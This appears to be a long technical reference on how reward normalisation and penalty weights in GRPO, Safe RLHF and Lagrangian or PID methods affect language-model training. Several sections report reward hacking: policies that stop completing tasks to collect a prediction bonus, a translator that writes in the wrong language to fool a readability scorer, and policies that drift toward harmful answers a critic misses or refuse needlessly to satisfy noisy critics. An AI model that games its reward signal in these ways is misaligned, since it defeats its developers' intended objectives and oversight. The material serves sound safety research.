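At the usual coefficient of 0.1, predictions can change the total reward for an attempt by at most 0.1, which is 1% of the reward for completing the task. But the policy often fails all four attempts in a group. Write $s_i$ for the prediction reward that attempt $i$ collects, before multiplying by $\lambda$. Wang's proposition is that if the prediction rewards dominate the spread within a group of failures, then

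$$A_i \;\to\; \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The coefficient has cancelled, as in the example above.

Wang trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7 to 9 in all three runs. Advantages could be this large because the software normalised every step of the four attempts together, up to 200 values at a time. All three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less, because the policy had learned to stay in situations it could predict perfectly and no longer completed tasks. As failures increased, groups in which all four attempts failed became more common, which gave the prediction reward more influence on training.

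Changing the normalisation prevented the collapse. The table gives success rates on 140 test tasks for policies trained from the same random seed.

| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full | 42.9% |
| Included | Full | 0.7% |
| Included | Subtracts the mean only | 52.9% |
| None | Subtracts the mean only | 57.9% |
| Included | Full, but ignores groups in which every attempt failed | 40.7% |

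Switching to mean subtraction did not revive a policy that had already collapsed. Gradually lowering the coefficient to zero worked only when Wang finished before the policy began to decline.

The prediction reward was a bonus from a program rather than a penalty from a learned critic, but the algebra is the same because subtracting a penalty is equivalent to adding a bonus for avoiding it. A harm critic could therefore have the same effect on prompts where the policy always succeeds or always fails, if the policy can find an easy way to lower the critic's score.

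But amplification doesn't guarantee a collapse. All of Wang's runs also had a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, and GRPO amplified it in the same way when every attempt failed. The runs with only that penalty never collapsed, presumably because avoiding invalid actions doesn't stop the policy from completing tasks. Most settings had only one run, and all the main comparisons used Qwen3 models.

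### How a heavy penalty weakens the task reward

When the task rewards in a group vary, the weight matters again, but it also changes the influence of the task reward. Suppose the policy answers correctly half the time, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The standard deviation of the task reward is 0.5, so without a penalty, right and wrong answers are 2 standard deviations apart.

Now add a critic that flags 10% of responses, independently of whether they are correct. At a penalty weight of 5, the variance of the net reward is

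$$0.25 + 5^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 2.5.$$

The standard deviation is 1.58, so the normalised gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 2 to $1/1.58$, or about 0.63. The table repeats the calculation for other weights.

| Penalty weight | Gap between right and wrong answers | Gap between unflagged and flagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 2.56 |
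| 5 | 0.63 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 3.29 |

Doubling the weight from 5 to 10 makes the penalty only 4% stronger but almost halves the influence of the task reward. A developer who raised the weight because flagged responses were still common would mostly slow learning on the task.

These figures are for very large groups. In a group of eight with four correct answers, the critic flags nothing 43% of the time, and the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers stays at 2. A single false alarm cuts the gap between the other right and wrong answers by about 70%, to 0.65 if the flagged answer is correct and 0.53 if it is wrong. If the flagged answer is correct, the wrong answers get slightly positive advantages (0.08), because the penalty pulls the group's mean reward below zero.

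Girgis and colleagues give the general formula. Let $S = R - \lambda\psi$ be the net reward, let $\sigma_R$, $\sigma_\psi$ and $\sigma_S$ be the standard deviations of the task reward, the critic's score and the net reward within a group, and let $Z_R$ and $Z_\psi$ be the standardised task reward and critic's score. Then

$$A = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R \;-\; \frac{\lambda\,\sigma_\psi}{\sigma_S}\,Z_\psi.$$

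The effective penalty weight is therefore $\lambda\sigma_\psi/\sigma_S$. In the example with a weight of 5, the penalty's effective weight is 0.95 and the task reward's is 0.32. Both change as the policy changes, even if $\lambda$ stays fixed.

They also worked out how the update responds to a change in the weight. Write $N_R$ and $N_\psi$ for the updates that the task reward and the critic's score would each produce if GRPO only subtracted the mean. With a single penalty, the actual update is $g = (N_R - \lambda N_\psi)/\sigma_S$, and its derivative is

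$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \lambda} = -\frac{N_\psi}{\sigma_S} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,\psi)}{\sigma_S^{2}}\;g.$$

The first term is the effect the developer wants, and the second is a side effect of the shared divisor. When the penalty and the task reward are independent, the covariance is negative, so the second term shrinks the whole update, including the part that comes from the task reward. At a weight of 5 in the example, it shrinks that part at a rate of 18% per unit of weight.

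The nominal weight can be misleading, as a small gridworld experiment shows. An agent had to reach a goal on a ten-by-ten grid in which a fifth of the tiles were lava. Reaching the goal earned 1, and each step onto lava subtracted the penalty weight. When Girgis and colleagues combined the reward and penalty before normalising, a lava weight of 0.01 reduced lava visits almost to the minimum. A likely reason is that the eight attempts in a group often all reached the goal or all missed it, which left lava as the main difference between them.

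### Normalising each score separately

The usual alternative is to standardise the task reward and the critic's score separately, and only then apply the weight:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)} \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{\psi_i - \mathrm{mean}(\psi)}{\mathrm{std}(\psi)}.$$

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proposed this with equal weights for all the scores. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added adjustable weights and a final step that standardises the advantages across the whole training batch, so that they don't grow with the number of scores.

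With this change, the weight matters again when the task rewards are equal. The four responses with critic scores of 0.1 and 0.2 now get advantages of $\pm\lambda$, before any scaling across the batch. When the task rewards vary, $\lambda$ sets the balance between task and penalty, regardless of how widely each is spread.

But $\lambda$ now applies to standardised scores, so developers can't carry over an old weight. In the example where the critic flags 10% of responses, a weight of 5 on the original scores corresponds to a weight of $5 \times 0.3/0.5 = 3$ on the standardised ones. A developer who switched to GDPO and kept the weight at 5 would reduce the gap between right and wrong answers from 0.63 to 0.39.

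Girgis and colleagues compared the two methods on driving and grade-school mathematics. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, progress and comfort. The model scored 0.651 before reinforcement learning.

| Task | Combined, then normalised | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, equal fixed weights | 0.445 | 0.490 |
| Driving, tuned fixed weights | 0.463 | 0.623 |
| Driving, self-adjusting weights | 0.743 | 0.774 |
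| Mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Mathematics, 3 billion parameters | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 73.1% | 88.7% |

In the driving run with self-adjusting weights and combined rewards, the weight for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the policy still missed the target. With separate normalisation, the policy responded within about 1,000 steps.

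The mathematics results are harder to interpret. The main reward was for short answers, and correctness was a constraint, also with a self-adjusting weight. At seven billion parameters, the less accurate model wrote answers less than half as long, so part of the difference comes from how each model balanced brevity and correctness. GDPO also normalises separately, yet it scored only 62.9%, 77.0% and 76.8% at the three sizes. Separate normalisation therefore explains only part of the improvement. All the penalties in these experiments came from rules rather than learned critics.

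#### What the GDPO experiments show

Liu and colleagues start from a different weakness of the combined reward. Suppose two responses are scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and one response earns neither. The other response leads by 2 points if it earns both rewards and by 1 point if it earns only one. GRPO gives the same pair of advantages in both cases, whereas GDPO gives the better response twice as large an advantage for earning both rewards as for earning one.

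In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right output format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. In a mathematics experiment with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens, a model trained with GRPO began to lose accuracy after about 400 steps, while one trained with GDPO kept improving. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the GRPO model finished at 23.1% and the GDPO model at 29.4%. The original model scored 29.8%, so GDPO mostly avoided a loss.

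In the tool experiment, removing the division by the standard deviation had the opposite effect from the one Wang found. GRPO with only mean subtraction produced no correctly formatted answers. A plausible explanation is that the same amplification was helpful here. When all the tool calls in a group are equally wrong, only the formatting differs, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that small difference into a strong signal. Amplifying a minor score is useful when it rewards something the developer wants, but harmful when the policy can exploit it.

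Separate normalisation doesn't always make the weight easier to use. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. It rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this weak effect to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%.

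#### Evidence from learned scorers

Ichihara and colleagues used learned scorers, which makes their work more relevant to learned critics. They trained models to translate English, scoring the translations separately for accuracy and readability. The accuracy score came from BLEURT, a trained model that compares a translation with a reference. For Chinese, the readability score came from another trained model, TRank.

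With GRPO, a Llama model learned to write text that wasn't Chinese, because TRank scored it as easy to read. The share of such outputs rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO and to 70.7% with mean subtraction alone, but fell to 5.6% with separate normalisation. GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in training, preferred the translations produced with separate normalisation to those of the original model in 71.7% of comparisons, compared with 33.2% for GRPO.

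A better scorer removed most of the difference between GRPO and separate normalisation. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty to TRank for text in the wrong language, the share of GRPO's outputs in the wrong language fell to 1.2%. GPT-4o-mini then preferred GRPO's translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, close to the 74.0% with separate normalisation.

The same approach can balance criteria in a rubric when a model judges each one. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trained models to describe images, using language and vision models to judge correctness, completeness and writing quality. Optimising one quality can easily damage another. A competing three-billion-parameter model gained 12.6 points on a test of how useful its captions were for answering questions, but lost 16.6 points on a test of overall preference, and its captions were three times as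 long as the original model's. The BalCapRL model gained 5.0 points on the first test and 30.2 on the second. The paper reports that normalising the judges' scores separately worked better than combining them first, though the full method also included a length limit and new reward criteria.

### What happens when the critic's scores are mostly noise

Normalising each score separately gives them all the same spread, whether or not the differences within a score are meaningful. This is a serious problem when a critic's scores barely vary within a group.

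Take four harmless answers, two right and two wrong, which the critic scores at 0.01 or 0.02. With a penalty weight of 1, the two methods give these advantages:

| Answer | Task reward | Critic's score | Combined, then normalised | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 2 |
| Right | 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.02 | −1.01 | −2 |

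A difference of 0.01 has little effect if GRPO combines the scores before normalising them. If it normalises them separately, the second right answer gets no more credit than the first wrong one. At a weight of 2, the second right answer gets an advantage of −1 and the first wrong answer gets +1, so training discourages the right answer and reinforces the wrong one. Separate normalisation amplifies such noise in every group, while combining the scores first amplifies it only when the task rewards are nearly equal.

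Rare flags cause a related problem. If the critic flags one response in a group of $G$ and gives the others equal scores, the standardised score of the flagged response is

$$Z_\psi = \sqrt{G-1}.$$

This is 2.6 for a group of 8, 3.9 for 16 and 7.9 for 64, however small the difference between the flagged score and the rest. (Wang's version of the limit, $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, is slightly lower because it uses the sample standard deviation.) Suppose a group of 16 has eight right answers and the critic wrongly flags one of them. With a weight of 1 and a critic score of 1, combining the reward and penalty before normalising gives that answer an advantage of −0.88, the same as a wrong answer. Normalising them separately gives it −2.87, while the wrong answers get −0.74.

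A strong reaction to a rare flag is desirable if the flag is right, but on ordinary prompts most flags may be wrong. If 1% of responses are harmful and the critic catches 80% of them but also flags 2% of harmless responses, about 71% of its flags are false alarms.

Some of Wang's runs support these concerns. In one, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance, which the policy couldn't influence. With full GRPO normalisation, success in the last part of training averaged 23.4%, compared with 49.5% without the noise, but the policy didn't collapse completely. Stretched noise can therefore greatly reduce success even if the policy can't exploit it. Wang also normalised the real prediction reward separately, as in GDPO, with a coefficient of 0.1. The two policies trained this way completed 27.9% and 32.1% of the test tasks, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for policies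 trained from the same seeds without the prediction reward.

In the translation results, the readability score that the policy exploited varied more than the accuracy score, so normalising them separately reduced the influence of the worse scorer. Separate normalisation would increase the influence of a flawed scorer that varies less than the task reward, but the translation results don't test this case. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when reward models differ in reliability.

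The closest test with a learned penalty is Jiang and colleagues' coding experiment, where standardising the self-report critic's scores within each group didn't help. This result fits the concern about noise, but it is weak evidence because there were only three such runs and the original penalty had also failed. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Ichihara and colleagues measured how much of the within-group variation in a critic's scores was noise, so the size of this effect for learned critics is unknown.

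### Other ways to set the scale

Several other methods avoid dividing each score by its own spread within the group. The table shows their results for the four responses with equal task rewards and critic scores of 0.1 and 0.2. The frozen method assumes that the critic's scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 before training.

| Method | Advantages at $\lambda = 1$ | Advantages at $\lambda = 0.1$ |
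|---|---|---|
| Combine, then normalise (GRPO) | ±1 | ±1 |
| Normalise separately | ±1 | ±0.1 |
| Subtract the mean only | ±0.05 | ±0.005 |
| CorrGRPO | ±0.05 | ±0.005 |
| Frozen statistics | ±0.17 | ±0.017 |

In the last three methods, small differences in the critic's scores produce small advantages, and lowering the weight makes them smaller still. Mean subtraction is the simplest, but the tool experiment shows that it can leave a minor objective too weak for the model to learn.

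#### Dividing by correlations

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep GRPO's combined reward but divide it by a number that depends on the correlations between its components, not on their size. With a task reward and one penalty, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \mathrm{mean}(S)}{\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $R$ and $-\lambda\psi$ within the group. If only one of the two varies, the divisor is 1. Changing the penalty weight from one positive value to another doesn't change $\rho$, so it doesn't weaken the task reward's part of the advantage.

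Hu and colleagues trained coding models with seven rewards for qualities such as passing tests and running quickly. A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5% over four benchmarks with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. CorrGRPO also had the best average at the three smaller model sizes. The rewards came from programs, so the experiments didn't test how CorrGRPO handles a noisy critic.

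The formula has a potential weakness when a penalty opposes the task reward. If harmful answers are more helpful and the critic flags them reliably, $R$ and $-\lambda\psi$ have a strong negative correlation. At $\rho = -0.99$, the divisor is 0.14 instead of the 1.41 for uncorrelated scores, so the same net rewards produce advantages ten times as large. At exactly −1, only the small constant in the divisor prevents division by zero. Limits on each policy update might contain the damage, but a developer should check for this problem before using the method with a safety penalty.

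#### Freezing the scale before training

A developer can also measure each score's mean and standard deviation on a sample of responses before training, then use those fixed values throughout. This keeps noise small, because a critic's scores are no longer divided by a tiny number when they barely vary within a group. Fixing the scale amounts to choosing a fixed weight in sensible units, since dividing the critic's score by 0.3 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 3.3. The method works only if the algorithm doesn't then divide the combined result by the group's standard deviation, which would make the weight cancel again.

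Ichihara and colleagues tested frozen statistics on translation, taking the values from an earlier year's data. The policy didn't exploit the readability score, and the results were only slightly worse than with separate normalisation in each group. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. They also warn that the statistics differ between types of text, which can make training unstable. A harm critic could have the same problem if its scores varied much more on medical questions than on everyday ones.

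#### Dividing by the spread of the whole batch

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch prevents a group with tiny differences from determining its own divisor, but still lets the scale adjust as training proceeds. Wang tried REINFORCE++, which normalises this way, with the combined reward that had made GRPO collapse. It did not collapse, but its success rate was 48.4%, compared with 55.2% without the prediction reward. PPO, which uses a value function instead of groups, also avoided collapse, while another algorithm that divides by the spread within groups collapsed like GRPO. Each comparison includes only one run with the prediction reward, but together they suggest that the danger comes from dividing within small groups rather than from normalisation in general.

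## Does letting the weight adjust itself keep training stable?

A fixed penalty weight has to suit the whole run, even though the policy, the critic's error rates and the effect of normalisation change during training. A multiplier can adapt to those changes because it rises when the average critic score exceeds a set limit and falls otherwise. Here $\tau$ denotes the limit, because $d$ now denotes the detection rate.

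### How Safe RLHF adjusts its weight

The Safe RLHF method of Dai and colleagues dates from 2023, and later papers still use it as a baseline. Each round of training repeats four steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. The algorithm adds the batch's average cost to a moving average $\bar{C}$, which smooths out differences between batches.
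3. It updates the multiplier with a learning rate $\alpha$:
$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar{C}_k-\tau).$$
4. PPO computes separate losses for reward and cost, subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost part from the reward part, and divides the result by $1+\lambda$.

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps a large multiplier $\lambda$ from causing a huge update. The helpfulness reward then has a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the harm penalty has a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so at a multiplier of 9 the weights are 10% and 90%. Raising the multiplier further hardly strengthens the penalty and mostly weakens the helpfulness reward.

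It also limits the critic's influence relative to the KL penalty. Dai and colleagues charge half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, so after the division its weight is $\beta/2$ whatever the multiplier. In the closed-form policy, an error of $\delta$ in the critic's score then changes a response's odds by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\lambda}{1+\lambda}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\beta}\right).$$

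With a fixed weight, the number multiplying $\delta/\beta$ is $\lambda$ and can grow without limit. Here it never exceeds 2.

Updating the multiplier's logarithm keeps the multiplier positive, but makes its percentage growth depend on its current size. Suppose the average cost is 1 above the limit and $\alpha$ is 0.04, the value used in the last two of the three training rounds. A multiplier of 0.1 then grows by 0.4% per update, while a multiplier of 5 grows by 22%. A multiplier that has shrunk while the cost was below the limit is therefore slow to recover.

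Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels. Human evaluators also found the final model much more helpful than the original. But each round used new preference data and newly trained critics, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the multiplier.

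A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those of Safe RLHF. This is reasonable evidence that adjusting the weight helped with this cost model. It is little evidence about stability, because the test compared final models and did not measure how much repeated runs varied.

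### Why multipliers oscillate

The simplest multiplier update adds a fixed fraction of the current violation to the weight:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + K_I(\bar{C}_k - \tau)\big).$$

The penalty weight is a running total of past violations, so it keeps growing while the cost is above the limit. The weight is at its highest when the cost reaches the limit, so the cost continues to fall. The weight comes down only after the policy has spent some time below the limit, and by then it is higher than it should be.

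This invented example shows the delay. Suppose the limit is 5% flagged responses and the right weight is 1. Each unit of weight above 1 lowers the flagged share by 4 percentage points per update, and each unit below 1 raises it by 4 points. The multiplier rises by 0.25 for every percentage point the flagged share is above the limit and falls by 0.25 for every point below. The last two columns add a correction that the next subsection explains.

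| Update | Flagged, running total only | Weight | Flagged, with correction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1 | 9% | 1 |
| 1 | 9% | 2 | 9% | 3 |
| 2 | 5% | 2 | 1% | 0 |
| 3 | 1% | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 4 | 1% | 0 | 5% | 1 |
| 5 | 5% | 0 | 5% | 1 |
| 6 | 9% | 1 | 5% | 1 |

At update 2 the policy is exactly at the limit, but the weight is twice what it should be. The running total then cycles forever. A chat model trained this way would alternate between being too cautious and too permissive, and its behaviour at release would depend on when the developer stopped the run.

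Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They recognised the pattern from control engineering, where a controller that responds only to accumulated error is called an integral controller. When an integral controller is badly tuned, its output lags the error by a quarter of a cycle, as the weight does here.

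The standard method provably converges under certain assumptions. One is that the weight changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy can violate the constraint for a long time before the penalty takes full effect.

### Adding proportional and derivative control

The remedy that Stooke and colleagues propose is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. If $e_k = \bar{C}_k-\tau$ is the current violation, the weight becomes

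$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,e_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\max(0,\ \bar{C}_k-\bar{C}_{k-1})\big),$$

where $I_k$ is the running total of violations, which never falls below zero.

- The proportional term, $K_P e_k$, responds to the violation now. It raises the weight immediately when the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost drops below.
- The integral term, $K_I I_k$, is the old update. It supplies whatever steady weight the constraint needs, because the proportional term disappears when the violation does.
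- The derivative term responds to a rising cost, even before it reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues ignore falling costs here so that the term never resists an improvement.

The proportional term works like friction. Let $a$ be how strongly the weight lowers the cost, and let $c$ be the strength of whatever already pulls the cost back to the limit, such as the KL penalty. In a continuous approximation, the violation follows

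$$\ddot{e} + (c + aK_P)\,\dot{e} + aK_I\,e = 0,$$

the equation of a spring with friction. The integral term is the spring and causes the oscillation, while the proportional term increases the friction. In the table's last two columns, a proportional term with $K_P = 0.25$ stops the cycle after three updates. (That value suits the example perfectly, which no developer could expect in practice.)

In the robot experiments, proportional control damped most oscillations across a wide range of $K_I$ values. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed them but made the weight jump between extremes, and the robots earned less reward. The derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

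Language models make this harder because the algorithm has to estimate the cost from a batch of responses. If the critic flags 5% of responses on average, the flagged share in a batch of 64 has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. The proportional and derivative terms react to this noise as they would to a real change. Averaging over ten batches cuts the standard deviation to 0.9 points, but the average lags the policy by about five batches, and delay causes oscillation.

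Stooke and colleagues also show that the controller's settings depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the right weight ten times as large, so a controller tuned for the old rewards reacts too slowly. They rescale the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient, which made learning nearly identical across rewards of 0.1, 1 and 10 times the original size. This rescaling is attractive for language models because reward models have arbitrary scales, but, like separate normalisation, it amplifies noise when the critic's scores barely vary.

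### How much tuning a multiplier still needs

With a multiplier, the developer has to choose several numbers instead of one fixed weight. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns that a large initial weight or learning rate can lead to low reward, while small ones can leave the constraint violated.

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, first titled *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues tested this systematically on eight simulated robot tasks, with about 2,500 training runs. They first trained policies with 25 fixed weights per task to map the best available trade-offs, then compared a good fixed weight with the simple multiplier and the PID multiplier. The table shows the two multipliers' results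 on the four navigation tasks, averaged over ten seeds.

| Task | Cost limit | Simple: return | Simple: cost | PID: return | PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 42.4 | 9.6 | 41.3 | 4.1 |
| Goal | 10 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 22.3 | 27.5 |
| Button | 10 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 3.8 | 15.6 |
| Push | 10 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 10.7 |
| Circle | 25 | 41.8 | 19.9 | 46.1 | 23.4 |
| Goal | 25 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 30.8 |
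| Button | 25 | 5.6 | 26.7 | 5.4 | 24.9 |
| Push | 25 | 4.4 | 25.4 | 5.5 | 20.4 |

With a limit of 10, the simple multiplier met the constraint on every task and PID met it on one. With a limit of 25, PID met it on three tasks and the simple multiplier met it on one, narrowly missing on the others. Fixed weights chosen from the sweep also missed the limit on several tasks. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best and that the ranking depends on the limit.

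This is weaker evidence against PID control than it looks. Spoor and colleagues set both $K_P$ and $K_I$ to 0.0001 and $K_D$ to zero, whereas Stooke and colleagues got their damping with a $K_P$ of 0.25 or 1. With so little proportional control, the test mainly shows that a PID multiplier isn't reliable at every gain setting.

Other results are mixed too. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and simple multipliers even after considerable tuning, and on one robot-arm task none of the multiplier methods converged. In the benchmark *GUARD* (2023), multiplier methods were the strongest on safety overall but struggled to learn the task with arm robots. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PID multipliers still oscillate and react late. Its alternative controller reduced violations by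 74% in the best case.

In all these benchmarks, the simulator counts collisions or measures speed exactly, so the experiments test how well the controller holds a correct measurement at its limit. For a language model, the measurement comes from a critic that makes mistakes, so even a perfect controller would hold the critic's estimate at the limit rather than the true quantity.

### What a faulty critic adds

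The arithmetic in this subsection is this reference's own. Suppose a share $h$ of the policy's responses is harmful, and the critic gives yes-or-no verdicts with detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$. The share of responses it flags is

$$m = f + (d-f)\,h.$$

The multiplier responds to $m$, but the developer cares about $h$. For a critic with $d>f$, the constraint $m\leq\tau$ is equivalent to

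$$h \leq \frac{\tau-f}{d-f}.$$

With a limit of 5%, different critics therefore allow very different amounts of harm:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Highest harmful share that looks acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 60% | 2% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 2% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 4% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 8% | none |

The third critic is nearly right on average only because its misses and false alarms almost cancel.

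#### When false alarms exceed the limit

The last critic in the table flags 8% of acceptable responses. Even if the policy produced nothing harmful, the measured violation rate would exceed the limit by 3 percentage points, so the multiplier would keep rising. What happens next depends on whether the policy can find responses the critic never flags.

Suppose it can, because the critic never flags refusals. In the earlier example of a workable weight, an acceptable answer earned 0.6 and a refusal earned 0. Refusing therefore becomes more rewarding once the weight exceeds $0.6/0.08 = 7.5$. The flagged share falls to 5% when the policy refuses a share $\rho$ of prompts such that

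$$0.08\,(1-\rho) = 0.05, \qquad \rho = 37.5\%.$$

At that point the multiplier stops rising and the constraint looks satisfied. The training curves look like those of a successful run, but the policy now refuses more than a third of prompts, and none of those refusals prevented harm. If the prompts varied, the policy would tend to refuse those whose answers earn the least reward per false alarm.

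If the critic flags refusals at the same 8% rate, no policy can satisfy the constraint, and the weight rises until it reaches a cap. With a cap of 20, dividing by $1+\lambda$ reduces the helpfulness reward to less than 5% of its original influence, so the update comes mostly from the critic's signal, including its noise.

Safe RLHF's logarithmic update makes this failure more abrupt. Costs in Safe RLHF have no fixed range, so bias could hold the average cost 1 above the limit. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and no cap, a multiplier that starts at 1 would then pass 10 after 24 updates and 100 after 27. The simple update with the same learning rate would reach about 2.1 after 27 updates.

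#### When misses hide violations

If a critic has no false alarms but detects only 60% of harmful answers, the policy can exceed a 5% limit on harmful answers undetected. If harmful answers are more helpful, training pushes their share as high as the constraint allows. That share can settle at $0.05/0.6 = 8.3\%$ while the critic flags exactly 5% of answers.

The detection rate can also fall during training, as the policy shifts towards harmful responses that the critic misses. If it falls to 20%, the constraint permits a harmful share of 25%. If it falls to 5%, every response could be harmful and the limit would still be met. The flagged share falls as the policy makes this shift, so the multiplier reduces the penalty as the critic becomes less useful. A smaller penalty also pushes the policy less strongly towards responses the critic misses, so the policy may exploit the critic less with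 a multiplier than with a large fixed weight. None of the experiments described here measured which effect is larger.

A developer who knows the critic's detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$ could correct the limit on the flagged share from $\tau$ to $f+(d-f)\tau$. For the critic with 90% detection and 8% false alarms, this changes the limit from 5% to 12.1%. The correction works only while both rates stay as measured, so the developer needs fresh labels to measure them again as the policy changes.

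#### False alarms in Safe RLHF's own cost model

False alarms on this scale may be a real problem. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) had human experts check Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts. The experts judged at least 714 responses safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model accepted only 86 of those and flagged the rest, at least 88%. One flagged response was a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues blame the cost model's sensitivity to keywords.

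The result is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which the cost models classified between 85% and 96% of test responses correctly. Pandit and colleagues drew most of their prompts from a test set designed around jailbreaks and sensitive topics, and labelled responses by their own rules. But a similar pattern appeared on XSTest, an outside benchmark that mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with prompts that are dangerous. Humans judged that Safe RLHF handled about 400 of the 450 prompts correctly, compared with 32 according to the cost model.

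Pandit and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the false alarms, but it miscounts the safety labels. They argue that the pairwise comparisons used to train the cost model multiply faster than the safety labels and can push a safe response's score above zero, into the unsafe range. Their example counts each label once per response. In the loss that Dai and colleagues wrote down, every comparison adds two label terms, so the label terms increase at the same rate as the comparisons. With that loss, the safe response in the example scores about −0.45, below zero as it should be, so the false alarms need another explanation.

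### Rival ways to enforce the limit

Several newer methods are claimed to be more stable than the simple multiplier, and some come with proofs. The guarantees below all apply to the learned critic's score. They extend to harm itself only if the critic is correct, or if the developer knows its error and allows for it when setting the limit.

#### A fixed penalty that switches off

Pandit and colleagues' method, CS-RLHF, drops the multiplier and maximises

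$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[\psi]-\tau\big)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$, plus the usual KL penalty. The penalty applies only while the average score is above the limit. This removes a weakness of ordinary fixed weights, which keep pushing the policy towards lower scores after it has met the limit.

They prove that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda\geq R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward. The proof implicitly assumes that the best policy satisfying the constraint earns a reward of at least zero. This assumption can fail because reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero. Without it, the same argument requires twice the weight, $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$. The theorem also applies only to the exact optimum, which training may not reach.

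A faulty critic causes the same problem as before. If its false alarms keep the measured score above the limit, the penalty never switches off and the method becomes an ordinary fixed penalty with a large weight. Near the limit, the penalty switches between full strength and zero from one batch to the next. Stooke and colleagues found that weights jumping between extremes reduced reward in robot training, although they didn't test this method.

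The experiments don't show that the fixed penalty caused any improvement, because CS-RLHF also had a new cost model. Pandit and colleagues leave separating the two effects to future work. People preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF for helpfulness in 54% of 1,172 comparisons and for harmlessness in 59%, counting ties as half. Pandit and colleagues also report that CS-RLHF produced 106 safe responses to 120 jailbreak prompts, against 22 for Safe RLHF, but they judged safety with the cost model used to train CS-RLHF.

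Their own comparison of weights shows that the choice still matters. A fixed weight of 30 moved every tested response into the safe range but made many responses much less helpful. A weight that varied between 3 and 10 left about half of the jailbreak responses in the unsafe range. The two settings differ both in the size of the weight and in whether it varies, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

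#### Optimistic updates

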